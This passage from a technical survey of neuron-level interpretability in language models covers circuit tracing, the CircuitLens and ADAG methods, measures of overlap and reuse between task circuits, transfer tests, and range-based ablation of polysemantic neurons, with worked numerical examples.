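"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 4.0 higher than the incorrect one, and the model with no neurons scores them equally. If keeping only the circuit gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If ablating only the circuit gives a difference of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05.

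With about 200 neurons, both measures were near perfect. Circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features did no better. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active units, which serve as the learned features. Integrated gradients, the older attribution method, needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one.

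The figure of 200 counts the same neuron twice if it acts at two tokens. It also leaves out attention, since the test replaces only neurons and leaves every attention head working. A list of neurons is also much simpler than a map of the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent.

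The result also covers only one task. A neuron in the agreement circuit may take part in other circuits, and its score on agreement sentences doesn't measure its role in them. Finding them requires tracing the neuron again on different text.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found separate learned features for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues then looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this form.

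For each question, they added up the logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of that total. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question, whose scores must add up to at least 128 per cent of the total. The sum can exceed 100 per cent because an early neuron often acts through a later one and both receive credit for the same effect, so the scores of neurons in different layers are not shares of a whole.

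From the 257, the researchers picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 6 | the word "capital" in several languages |
| state | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

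Choosing 23 neurons by hand makes it easier to find the expected groups, so the resemblance to the features in Claude is weak evidence by itself. The researchers got stronger evidence by steering the model, multiplying the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

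They then steered one neuron from the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079, on all 50 questions. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. In most questions, this could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This shows that the neuron matters for questions about state capitals, but all 50 questions have the same form. It may do something else in a recipe or a legal contract. One neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", which suggests that a neuron's role in one circuit can seem not to fit its general description.

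L28/N10436, the neuron for years and days of the week, is a clearer case. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems and tested whether each neuron's score could separate sums by their final digit. On its negative side, this neuron's score separated sums ending in 7 from all others with an AUC of 0.99. Its description mentions presidents and historical timelines but not arithmetic.

The neuron therefore takes part in at least two tasks, but it may have only one meaning. In the years 2017 and 1797, it activates just before the final 7, so it may promote numbers that end in 7 in both tasks. Upstream attribution would still separate the two tasks, since a date and a pair of numbers to add activate the neuron through different paths. Interpreting N1 as "found on land" raised the same problem.

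### Twelve neurons excluded by hand

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from the circuits in these case studies. Each neuron is in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 23, and one is L23/N306. They were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. The researchers judged that such neurons did not provide useful information about any particular task.

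Removing these 12 neurons is reasonable when the aim is to read a circuit, but it affects a study of shared neurons because they are the most widely shared of all. Removing them makes circuits look more separate than they are, though unrelated circuits look alike if they are kept. A neuron that is always active can also vary in strength between contexts, and this variation may carry information. It would be safer to trace circuits with these neurons included, then report the comparison both with and without them.

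### Transcoders and CircuitLens

An alternative is to replace the neurons with the units of a transcoder before tracing. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP, with many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) found in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that these units were at least as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

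Transcoders also make attribution simpler. Each unit, or learned feature, has an encoder vector that determines what activates it and a decoder vector that it adds to the residual stream. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The second factor depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input. If it equals 2, an activation of 3 contributes 6 and an activation of 0.5 contributes 1. Only the activations of the earlier features change between contexts.

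Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use these contributions in a method called CircuitLens, which sorts the contexts of one feature by circuit. It splits transcoder features rather than the original neurons. Learned features are supposed to have one meaning each, but many still respond to several things. The method has five steps:

1. Sample 100 texts that activate the feature, from the whole range of activations.
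2. For each text, list the earlier features that contributed strongly, and the attention heads that brought in important information, along with how far back it came from.
3. Drop contributors that appear in too few of the texts.
4. Compare every pair of lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of contributors on both lists divided by the number on at least one.
5. Cluster the texts with DBSCAN, which leaves isolated points out, like the related algorithm in DUNE.

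The sampling in step 1 favours rare strong activations. CircuitLens divides the activation range into 20 bins and gives each text a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of texts in its bin, so the whole bin has a weight of n^0.1. A bin of 10,000 weak activations then has only twice the weight of a bin of 10 strong ones.

Suppose a feature activates on "bank" in three texts about loans and one about a river. In each text, the activation has three contributors.

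| Text | Contributors |
|---|---|
| loan 1 | loan, money, head H |
| loan 2 | loan, money, wages |
| loan 3 | loan, money, cashier |
| river | river, otter, head H |

The first two lists share "loan" and "money" out of four different contributors, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Every other pair of loan texts also has a similarity of 0.5. The river text shares only head H with loan 1, out of five different contributors, for a similarity of 1/5 = 0.2, and it shares nothing with the other two loan texts.

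DBSCAN groups texts by distance, which here is 1 minus their similarity. The loan texts are 0.5 apart, and the river text is 0.8 from the nearest loan text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat texts as neighbours if they are at most 0.7 apart, and require a text to have at least two neighbours to start a cluster. With these settings, the loan texts form a cluster and the river text is an outlier. If the limit were 0.8, the river text would join the loan cluster because of head H alone.

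Contributors that appear on every list have a similar effect. If three of them were on all four lists, the river text would share four of eight contributors with loan 1 and three of nine with each of the others. Its distances would fall to 0.5 and 0.67, and all four texts would form a single cluster. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found three features that contributed on most inputs, much like the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded. Step 3 drops only rare contributors, so it does not remove such features.

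Step 3 can also hide a rare circuit. If a contributor must appear in at least 10 per cent of the texts, and a circuit is active in only 5 of the 100, step 3 removes every contributor that belongs only to that circuit before the comparison starts.

For one feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, the clusters corresponded to visibly different circuits. In one cluster, the feature activated on ordinary words such as "our" and "in", but the earlier features that drove it were about arms, joints and other anatomy, and it helped the model name a body part next. The activating words alone would not have revealed this cluster. In another cluster, the earlier features were for dashes and hyphenated expressions such as "first-in-first-out".

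The average number of clusters varied widely between the four layers in the analysis.

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Clusters per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

These averages are not counts of meanings. In layer 0, the method has little to separate because there are no earlier features and only the layer's own attention heads can contribute. Layer 12's averages are harder to interpret because it has the largest share of features whose texts are all outliers.

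In the other layers, the method often splits a single meaning. One feature responds mainly to colour words, often for clothing. With the usual limit of 0.7, CircuitLens put texts about white clothes in one cluster and green or black containers in another, and left out white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock. With a limit of 0.8, all these texts formed one cluster, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues considered this interpretation clearer. The texts all shared earlier features for colours and materials, so the smaller clusters were variations within one circuit.

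CircuitLens has a language model describe each cluster and then merge the descriptions into one for the whole feature. The paper's main scores are for this merged description only, so they do not show which clusters are real. A fairer test would check whether a new text that fits one cluster's description activates the feature through that cluster's contributors.

One could apply the same five steps to an ordinary neuron by using RelP scores to list its contributors. Neurons are active much more often than transcoder features, so the lists would be longer and depend more on the cut-off for a strong contribution. But they would describe the model itself rather than a transcoder's approximation of it.

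### ADAG's attribution profiles

CircuitLens compares what drives a feature but not what the feature does next. ADAG records both for each neuron, in an attribution profile made of two lists:

- **Input attribution:** how much each token in the text contributed to the neuron's activation.
- **Output contribution:** how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

A neuron's input attribution and output contribution both use activation times gradient, with RelP's changes. For the question about Dallas, a neuron's input attribution might be mostly on "Dallas", and its output contribution might raise "Austin" and lower "Oklahoma".

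ADAG uses these profiles to group different neurons that play the same role. On each text, it calculates the cosine similarity between two neurons' input attributions and between their output contributions, and sets any negative similarity to zero. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2AC / (A + C)

where A is the input similarity and C is the output similarity. If either is zero, so is S. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on "Austin" therefore do not end up together. ADAG averages S over the texts in which both neurons appear and clusters the neurons by the result, with the number of clusters set by the user.

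On the questions about state capitals, this almost eliminated pairs of neurons with entirely opposite effects within the same cluster. With 16 clusters, such pairs made up 0.1 per cent of all pairs within clusters, compared with 14.4 per cent when k-means clustered the profiles directly.

Arora and colleagues then divided the neurons into 64 clusters and had language models label them. To test a cluster's effect on the Dallas question, they set its activations to zero. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Without the cluster labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 per cent. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. These results agree with the earlier steering, but this time the neurons were not selected by hand.

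Even within one narrow task, the same cluster of neurons can also matter for one question and hardly at all for another. Ablating the cluster labelled "capital city initiation" reduced "Austin" to 87.9 per cent, but on a question about California it left "Sacramento" at 93.8 per cent, about the same as after most of the other ablations.

### Comparing one neuron across contexts

ADAG compares different neurons on the same text. The same profile could also be used to compare one neuron across different texts, but the ADAG paper does not test this.

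The main obstacle is that attributions to tokens can't be compared directly across texts, as they can for two neurons on the same text, because the fourth token of one text has nothing to do with the fourth token of another. Matching tokens by their role in the sentence doesn't solve this. In "For money, I went to the bank" and "For fishing, I went to the bank", a neuron at "bank" might get most of its activation from the clue word both times, so the two profiles would look the same even though the clues imply different senses of "bank". Tokens have to be grouped by meaning, for example into "bank", words about money and words about rivers. Another option is to compare contributions from earlier neurons instead of tokens, since the same neurons exist in every context.

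The output lists also need a common set of next tokens. ADAG uses the most likely tokens for each text, and the two texts' tokens may not overlap, so it makes sense to choose a fixed set that includes likely continuations of both.

Suppose the neuron has these profiles:

| Context | From "bank" | From money words | From river words | Effect on "loan" | Effect on "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
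| money | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| fishing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The input similarity is 0.16 and the output similarity is 0.25, so both the causes and the effects differ. ADAG's combined score is 0.19.

Suppose the neuron had the same effects in both contexts, with 0.8 on "loan" and 0.1 on "fish". The output similarity would be 1, but the combined score would rise only to 0.27. The harmonic mean works well for grouping neurons, where a difference in either inputs or outputs is a reason to keep them apart. For one neuron in two contexts, it hides the most important distinction, which is whether the neuron's effects differ between them, so the two similarities should be kept separate.

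| Inputs | Outputs | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| similar | similar | one circuit |
| different | similar | one meaning with several causes |
| similar | different | one cause, which later layers use differently |
| different | different | two circuits, and perhaps two meanings |

L28/N10436 may belong in the second row if it promotes a number ending in 7 for both dates and sums. Neurons in the fourth row are the best candidates for splitting into virtual neurons.

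Neither similarity score has a natural cut-off. Output contributions also depend on the rest of the text, because later layers may respond differently to the same neuron after different words. The comparison therefore needs a baseline from several contexts with the same meaning. If two texts about money can have an output similarity as low as 0.25, then a similarity of 0.25 between a text about money and one about fishing is not evidence of a second circuit.

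## Measuring what two circuits share

Tracing a task gives a list of the neurons that matter for it, and a neuron on the lists for two tasks is a candidate for splitting. The number of shared neurons depends heavily on how long the lists are and how the researcher combines examples. Two tasks can also share a neuron just because every task relies on it.

### Four measures on two small circuits

Suppose a language model can name capitals and add numbers. A researcher traces four examples of each task and keeps the four highest-scoring neurons for each example.

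| Example | Naming capitals | Adding numbers |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 10, 11 |
| second | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 10, 11, 12 |
| third | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 1, 10, 13, 14 |
| fourth | 1, 3, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 15, 16 |

The researcher builds one circuit per task by keeping the neurons that appear in at least half of that task's examples. That leaves neurons 1, 2 and 3 for capitals, and neurons 1, 10 and 11 for addition. The two circuits share one of their five distinct neurons, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/5 = 0.2.

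Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add three measures of how well a circuit represents its task. One of these, reuse, is the average share of an example's neurons that belong to the task's circuit. For capitals, the shares are 3/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 2/4, so reuse is 62.5 per cent. If a neuron had to appear in every example to belong to the circuit, only neuron 1 would remain and reuse would fall to 25 per cent.

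The other two measures require ablation. Suppose it has these effects on accuracy:

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy on capitals | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 80% |
| capitals circuit | 30% | 45% |
| addition circuit | 75% | 50% |
| three random others | 84% | 76% |

Necessity compares the circuit with the same number of random neurons:

necessity = (accuracy without the random neurons − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

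This gives (84 − 30)/90 = 0.6 for capitals and (76 − 50)/80 = 0.325 for addition. The specificity gap is how much a task's accuracy drops when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when other tasks' circuits are ablated. For capitals, it is 60 − 15 = 45 points. For addition, it is 30 − 35 = −5 points, because ablating the capitals circuit lowers addition accuracy more than ablating addition's own circuit does. The addition circuit is therefore necessary but not specific. The Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this.

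Neuron 4 contributes to one example of each task but falls below the threshold, so it is in neither circuit. Low overlap between two circuits therefore doesn't rule out shared neurons that are active in only some examples.

A measured overlap should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of k neurons from a layer of n have a Jaccard overlap of about k/(2n − k). Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, used random draws as the baseline when comparing sets of neurons in a network that reconstructs speech from brain recordings. For sets of 32, the chance overlap is about 0.33 in the early layer of 64 neurons and 0.03 in the later layer of 512. The overlaps they measured were no higher than chance in the early layer and roughly five to eight times chance in the later one.

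### Circuits of neurons and circuits of whole components

Li and Subramani applied these measures to six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, the easy and challenge sets of ARC (a collection of science exam questions), and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a ring to" should continue with "Tom".

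They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they traced 1,000 examples and tested ablations on 200 others. They built every circuit twice, once from components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once from single neurons. Each model had 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

They also repeated the work with two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG. RelP freezes parts of the nonlinear steps. EAP-IG compares an example with an altered version that has a different answer, and multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient averaged over five points between the two inputs. The main results use only the units that rank in the top 10 per cent in at least half of the examples.

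| Circuit | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits contain mostly the same units from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they cover only a small part of what the tracing finds in each example. The pattern also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

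Component circuits overlap because MLP blocks dominate many of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10 per cent is 24 components, and the model has 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contained 24 of those 26 blocks would share at least 22, whatever the tasks were. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any of the neurons that matter.

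Neuron reuse may be low because the circuits include too many neurons. The top 10 per cent of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B is about 23,000, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in a larger Llama model. Many of the 23,000 may contribute little and change at random between examples, which would lower reuse. Neuron reuse was far below component reuse at every circuit size tested, but even the smallest size, the top 1 per cent, includes about 2,300 neurons.

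**How specific the neuron circuits are.** The gap does not correct for circuit size, which varies widely. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, compared with an average of about 2,600 for the other five tasks. Ablating it still removed more than half of the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, while ablating another task's circuit removed less than a third on average, so size cannot explain the difference.

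The overlap between neuron circuits was close to zero for every pair of tasks except the two ARC sets, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Even an overlap close to zero can be above chance. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit shared an average of 51 neurons with each other task's circuit, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.02, while random circuits of the same sizes would share about nine. Some of the excess may arise because the circuits are concentrated in the same layers, but the shared neurons are a sensible place to look for polysemantic neurons.

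IOI is an exception to the specificity result, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. A similar test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI examples also had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A consensus circuit can therefore leave out the features that select the name.

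Learned features did not otherwise remove the trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested this way, average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28.3 and 29.7 per cent of normal accuracy. The main advantage of features was that their circuits had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits.

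The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. With components, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the method affected the circuit more than the task did. With neurons, circuits from the two methods for the same task overlapped more than circuits from one method for most pairs of tasks. Any comparison of a neuron's contexts should therefore use the same method for all of them, and ideally also check whether a shared neuron appears on both methods' lists.

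### A shared algorithm or machinery every task needs

Earlier work treated overlap as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads about three coloured objects and names the colour of one. They listed the most important 2 per cent of attention heads for each task. Of the 32 heads on either list, 25 were on both, an overlap of 78 per cent.

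The two tasks look different but have similar steps. In IOI, some heads detect that "Anna" appears twice, and "inhibition heads" stop the later "mover heads" from attending to that name. The mover heads then copy the remaining name. In the colour task, many of the same heads detect that the question repeats an object's name. Three other heads pass on which object it is, and largely the same mover heads copy its colour.

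Li and Subramani point out that overlap alone does not show whether two circuits share an algorithm or only components that every task needs. Their component circuits overlapped even for addition and science questions. Two of the heads common to all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B seem to be general-purpose. One sends most of its attention to the start-of-text token. The other attends to digits in addition and to names in IOI, so it may serve any task that depends on particular words in the prompt.

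Merullo and colleagues give two further pieces of evidence for a shared algorithm. The first is a comparison with a less similar task, in which the model completes the end year of a war. Of the 18 components in that circuit, only three were also in the IOI circuit and only four in the colour circuit. The 78 per cent overlap between the IOI and colour circuits is therefore not typical of any two tasks in this model.

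The second is an intervention. The inhibition heads are active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and the model's accuracy is only 49.6 per cent. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one other head from the IOI circuit to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. They had to know which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model could have solved the task unaided. The stronger evidence is that the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from their role in IOI.

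These results conflict less than they seem to, because Merullo and colleagues left MLP blocks out of the IOI and colour circuits, and MLP blocks made up most of the components that Li and Subramani found in every task. Because of that omission, the 78 per cent figure does not measure how many neurons the two tasks share.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of a shared algorithm at the level of neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a cycle of 12. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, help compute the sum for months and for the other cyclic concepts tested. Someone who looked only at the text that activates one of these neurons might call it polysemantic, even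 though it does the same arithmetic each time.

Two circuits can overlap simply because their tasks share an answer format. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight attention heads using prompts made of repeated symbols, then ablated them while the model compared written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. But both tasks asked for "yes" or "no", so the heads may help produce that answer rather than weigh evidence.

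### Running one task's circuit on another

A more direct test of whether two circuits are interchangeable is to run one on the other's task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this for ten tasks in five models. To test an addition circuit on subject-verb agreement, for example, they ran the model on an agreement sentence but replaced the value on every connection outside the circuit with the value from a sentence with the opposite answer. The score is the share of the difference between the two sentences, in preference for the originally correct verb, that survives this substitution. If the preference is 3 on the original sentence, −3 on the opposite one and −2 with the substitution, the score is (−2 + 3)/(3 + 3), or about 0.17.

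The arithmetic and language circuits mostly failed on each other's tasks. Even a circuit for finding the structure of a sentence did poorly at finding the first operation in an expression such as "6 + 2 × 5", and vice versa. But circuits for calculating with digits and with number words behaved alike, although their inputs used different vocabulary.

Some circuits had little structural overlap but still transferred between tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few important connections may support several tasks, and that counting every connection equally hides them. They therefore warn that low overlap does not prove that two circuits are independent.

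Successful transfer can also overstate how much two circuits share. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression in words could also calculate the expression's value reasonably well. But that circuit was fixed at 2.5 per cent of the model's connections, probably more than spelling required. Transfer from the spelling circuits weakened when Kisako and colleagues kept only as many connections as each circuit needed for its own task.

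Overlap is only a rough guide to transfer, even between versions of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) covers 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI sentences with different wording. The median overlap was 0.45 where neither circuit worked on the other variant, 0.55 where only one did, and 0.54 where both did. So there is no obvious threshold above which two circuits count as the same. A single task may also involve several circuits, which is another possible reason for low reuse across its examples.

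### Whether a shared unit does the same thing

Two circuits may contain the same unit but use it differently. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that 73 per cent of a task's key attention heads stayed the same when the prompt style changed, and that these heads produced the same outputs. But when different tasks share a head, its outputs often differ.

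Comparing tasks usually means comparing different texts, which makes it hard to tell whether the task or the text caused a difference. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) avoid this by changing only the instruction. Each prompt states whether three links are present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asks whether the first two form a path, and another asks about the direct link from A to C. They nudge an attention head by the same amount under both instructions and measure how much later parts of the model change. In one small model, switching the instruction from the path to the direct link more than doubled a head's influence on a later head and reduced its influence on another part of the network by about a fifth.

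In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett kept even the instruction fixed. Each prompt asked about the first or the second fact, but they edited an early layer's activations to resemble those of a prompt asking about the other. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B then answered about the other fact in all 512 cases where the two answers differed.

To see what each head responded to, the researchers changed one fact at a time and measured how much the head's output changed. When the prompt asked about the first fact, the edit raised the second fact's share of the total response by 79 percentage points in one Gemma head and by 97 in a later one. In Qwen, the increases were 69 and 92 points.

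Each head may still have only one function, such as passing on whichever fact the question asks about, even though its inputs vary. The heads also had little effect on the answer individually. Restoring either one to its original output reversed at most 1.6 per cent of the change in the model's preference.

A test on versions of the two models trained further on such questions gives stronger evidence that context changes a unit's effect. When the fact in question could affect the answer, the same small change to one head's output produced a squared response in a later head that was 1.4 times as large in Gemma, and 1.5 times as large in Qwen, as when the fact could not. Since the head and the change were the same in both cases, the difference must come from the rest of the network.

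All of these results concern attention heads, not neurons. A head can copy different information from one prompt to the next, whereas a neuron can only add the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. But different inputs can activate the neuron in different contexts, and later layers can respond differently to what it adds. Testing this for a neuron would require the same design, with the text held fixed and only the task changed.

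### Repair between circuits with little overlap

If a shared neuron can have different effects, circuits with few neurons in common might also do the same job. Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested this in *Artificial Unintelligence?* with tasks that move one or two steps forwards or backwards through a cycle, such as the days of the week or the months. In Qwen2.5 7B, they found a small set of neurons in one layer for each of seven tasks. When the layer's other neurons were zeroed, each set preserved at least 80 per cent of the layer's contribution to the correct answer on the prompts used to choose that set. The median Jaccard overlap between the sets was only 0.122.

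To test transfer from months to weekdays, researchers ran a weekday prompt with the month circuit's neurons set to zero. They then set those neurons to their activations on a month prompt from the matching point in the cycle. The restoration score is the fraction of the lost preference for the correct answer that this second step recovers. If the preference is normally 5, falls to 2 when the neurons are set to zero and recovers to 4, the score is (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.67.

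Activations from a prompt with the same shift, such as one step forwards in both tasks, scored 0.651 higher on average than those from a prompt with a different shift. Desai and Pendharkar conclude that circuits with little overlap can repair each other when their operations match.

The other controls make this less convincing. On average, the matching activations scored only 0.252 higher than the mean of three controls: the wrong shift, activations from the opposite point in the cycle, and a random set of neurons. If the 0.252 and 0.651 averages cover the same comparisons, the matching activations beat the last two controls by only about 0.05 on average. Most of the 0.651 would then come from the wrong shift doing badly, perhaps because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer, rather than from the matching circuit repairing the model especially well.

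The experiment also silences and refills the month circuit's neurons, not the weekday circuit's. Silencing them damages the weekday task only because some of them matter for it, even though most are missing from the weekday circuit. The low overlap may therefore mean that the weekday list is incomplete. A search for a small set of neurons that performs well enough can leave out neurons that carry duplicate information, and more than one such set may exist. A task may therefore use a neuron that is missing from its circuit.

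## Testing a separation by intervening on the neuron

If a neuron serves two circuits, it should be possible to disable its role in one and leave the other working. An intervention on either role should change the network's behaviour only in that role's contexts. Both roles need to be tested, because an effect limited to one context could also occur if that context were easier to disrupt. The earlier steering of L23/N8079 did not test this, because every text was a question about a capital.

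### Four interventions on N1

Silencing N1 in the toy network fails the test, because it turns a car into a boat as well as losing the cat.

Cutting only the connection from N1 to the cat readout passes the test. The cat readout becomes ReLU(−N2), which is always 0, so the network can no longer detect cats. A car image still gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at the car readout. Cutting only the connection from N1 to the car readout stops the network from detecting cars but leaves cat detection intact.

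| Intervention | Cat image | Car image |
|---|---|---|
| none | cat | car |
| silence N1 | nothing | boat |
| silence N1 only on cat images | nothing | car |
| silence N1 when its activation is near 1 | nothing | boat |
| cut N1 → cat readout | nothing | car |
| cut N1 → car readout | cat | nothing |

N1 also has a negative connection to the boat readout, which stops N2 from reporting a boat when the image shows a car. Cutting only this connection makes the network report both a car and a boat. One role can therefore use several connections, so cutting one may remove only part of the role.

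A researcher can cut a single connection in a transformer by subtracting the neuron's contribution to the residual stream from one later unit's input and leaving it in place for all the others. The researcher has to trace the circuits first to know which later units belong to each.

### Why switching by context proves little

Silencing N1 only on cat images gives the same result in the table as cutting its connection to the cat readout. But the first intervention could not have affected the car results, because it does nothing to car images.

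Suppose a neuron detects fur and nothing else. If a researcher silences it only on images of black cats, the network may miss black cats but still recognise white ones. That would not mean the network has separate circuits for black and white cats.

Switching by context can show whether a neuron matters in each context. To test for separate circuits, the intervention has to apply to every input, so that it could also disrupt the other contexts. Cutting a connection does this, but the toy network's design still partly guarantees the result, since the connection to the cat readout cannot affect the car readout. In a real network, a later neuron usually influences many outputs, so if the cut leaves the neuron's other role intact, that is stronger evidence of separate circuits.

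### Silencing a range of activations

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues tested an intervention that depends on the neuron's activation rather than on a label for the context. The neurons they studied are again components of a layer's output.

Haider and colleagues first measured how many neurons two classes of text, such as two news topics, share. For each class, they ranked the neurons by average absolute activation and kept the top 30 per cent. They count a neuron on more than one list as polysemantic, which is a loose criterion because a neuron with large activations on all text will appear on every list. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent.

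They then gave each neuron a range for each class:

range = μ ± 2.5σ

where μ is the neuron's average activation on texts of that class and σ is the standard deviation. If the activations are normally distributed, this covers about 99 per cent of them. The intervention sets the neuron to zero when its activation falls inside the target class's range and otherwise leaves it alone.

Suppose a neuron averages 4 on sports texts, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its sports range is 3 to 5. If it averages 1 on business texts with the same standard deviation, silencing the sports range almost never changes its activations on them. If it averages 3 on business texts, about half of its activations on them fall inside the sports range and are set to zero. For N1, whose activation is 1 on both cats and cars, silencing a range is no better than silencing the whole neuron.

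The main experiments intervened just before the output, on half of the layer's neurons in GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the share of comparisons between two classes in which a neuron's activations overlapped by less than 25 per cent.

| Model and texts | Target class: whole neurons | Target class: ranges | Other classes: whole neurons | Other classes: ranges | Little overlap |
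|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 67% |
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 23% |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 22% |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 | 27% |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 | 18% |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 4% |

Silencing ranges damaged the target class about as much as silencing whole neurons, and damaged the other classes less. The benefit was largest where the activations overlapped least. Silencing ranges avoided 90 per cent of the damage to other classes for encyclopedia topics in GPT-2, but only 15 per cent for emotions in Llama. The other classes in Llama still lost 48 to 66 points, so the intervention was far from specific.

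Silencing ranges also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text than silencing whole neurons. Its perplexity on Wikipedia was 7.0 before any intervention, about 8 with ranges silenced and about 12 with whole neurons silenced.

A wider range catches more of the target class but also more of everything else. In a test on news topics in GPT-2, widening the range from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations reduced accuracy on the target class from 90 to 61 per cent. Widening it further, to 4.5, reduced target-class accuracy by less than two more points, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 93 to 88 per cent.

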